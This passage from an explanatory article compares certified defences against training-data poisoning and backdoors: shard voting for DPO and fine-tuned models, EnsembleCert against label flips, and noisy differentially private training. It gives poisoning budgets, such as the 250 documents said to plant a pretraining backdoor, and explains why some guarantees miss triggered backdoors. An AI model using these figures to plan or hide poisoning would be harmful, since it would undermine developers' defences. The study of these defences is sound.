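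Ghitu and Wicker used 500 shards in a different task, supervised fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool. Each shard held 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison 249 examples to force a different tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples needed to 163.

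The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. Its experiments don't support this, because the two tests differ in the task and the number of shards as well as the training method. Unpoisoned models usually agree on which tool to choose, because there is usually one right answer, but their votes split on how to begin an open-ended reply, because many openings are acceptable.

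Voting on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens cuts the computation needed for the validity certificates by a factor of five. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, it gave similar guarantees for the first two phrases and stronger ones for later phrases. This happened because the models tended to give the same stock refusals, particularly when each had little data. Identical refusals produce large majorities, so a certificate can be strong because the ensemble has become less useful.

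### Looking inside each shard

The voting guarantee assumes that one poisoned comparison is enough to change a shard's vote, which is very pessimistic for a shard of 8,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (April 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each shard model can withstand. Its method, EnsembleCert, then finds the combination of shards that would let an attacker change the overall result with the fewest false labels. If an attacker must change six votes and each takes at least eight false labels, the attack needs at least 48 false labels instead of six.

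The calculation for each shard is the hard part. For extremely wide networks, training is equivalent to a simpler method that compares a new input with the training examples. With strong enough regularisation, every training example gets the same weight whatever its label. The prediction is then a vote among the training labels, weighted by similarity to the input, and the exact number of label flips needed to change it is easy to find. However, the model can't learn to give some examples more weight than others. For networks of ordinary width, the result is only approximate, but it gets more accurate as the width grows.

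When the certificates account for each model's own resistance, using more shards can weaken the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the median certified budget fell from 219 label flips with 10 shards to 173 with 1,000. On handwritten digits, it fell from 356 with 12 shards to 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the photographs had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

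The paper doesn't test preference data. The method would suit a reward model well, because the label of a comparison is also a choice between two options. But it would certify only which of two given answers the reward model ranks higher, and only against label flips. It would suit a policy less well, because a policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and its training labels are not tokens.

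### Adding noise to the training

A further guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for training on sensitive records without revealing them. The developer limits how much each record can influence a training step and adds random noise, so that changing a few records barely alters the probability of any outcome. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect policies that learn from recorded games. In the simplest version, and ignoring a small allowance for failure, the average reward after poisoning is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times the average reward without it. The value of $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of poisoned records and shrinks with the amount of noise. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69, the policy keeps at least half its average reward.

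For the Atari game Freeway, the defence guaranteed that the policy kept at least half its reward when an attacker poisoned 7.17% of the 976 recorded games, or about 70. For Breakout, the figure was 2.05%. An earlier voting-based method reached 0.008% in both games. The noise reduces performance even without an attack. In Freeway, one algorithm's average score fell from 20.1 to between 16 and 17, and in Breakout the highest noise level reduced another algorithm's score from 389 to 103.

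Liu and colleagues didn't apply the method to preference data, where it would be harder to use. They estimated the average reward by training 50 copies of the policy and playing 500 games, in which the score gives the true reward. A developer who trains on comparisons has no such score. The learned reward model can't replace it because it is trained on the same suspect data, so the developer would need trustworthy people to judge the answers. The guarantee also covers only the average over the random noise in training, so a single copy could do worse.

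### Gradient, policy or output

| Defence | What the proof protects | Budget | Main cost | Tested on preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | The gradient and, through it, a log-linear policy | Any $K$, but uninformative above about $0.15/d$ of the data | Loss of informative comparisons | Yes, with fixed features |
| Voting on tokens | The exact tokens of one answer | Up to 9 comparisons with 20 shards | Running every shard model for each token | Yes, with DPO |
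| EnsembleCert | The predicted class of one input | Median of 219 labels out of 50,000 | Very wide networks and strong regularisation | No |
| Noisy training | The average reward, or one action | About 7% of recorded games at best | Lower reward without an attack, and many copies | No |

The proofs in this table rule out different kinds of harm, so a defence with a larger budget isn't necessarily stronger. A guarantee about average reward gives almost no protection against a backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the attacker can ruin every answer to those prompts and lower the average by at most 0.01% of the reward scale. Trimming can also miss a backdoor, because a comparison that teaches the trigger can have an ordinary score.

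Voting is the only one of these defences that can certify a DPO-trained language model's answer to a particular prompt. The developer can compute the certificate when the prompt arrives, so it also applies to prompts that contain a secret trigger. Certificates computed in advance for a thousand ordinary prompts would not cover those. If the winning answer's lead in votes is too small, the system could refuse to answer or ask a person to check.

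To be useful against the attacks seen so far, voting would have to withstand far more than nine poisoned comparisons. In pretraining, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and withstanding 250 poisoned comparisons requires at least 501 shards. If a dataset the size of Olmo 3's were split that way, each shard would have about 519 comparisons. The certified DPO models had about 8,000 per shard and still disagreed about the first word of many answers.
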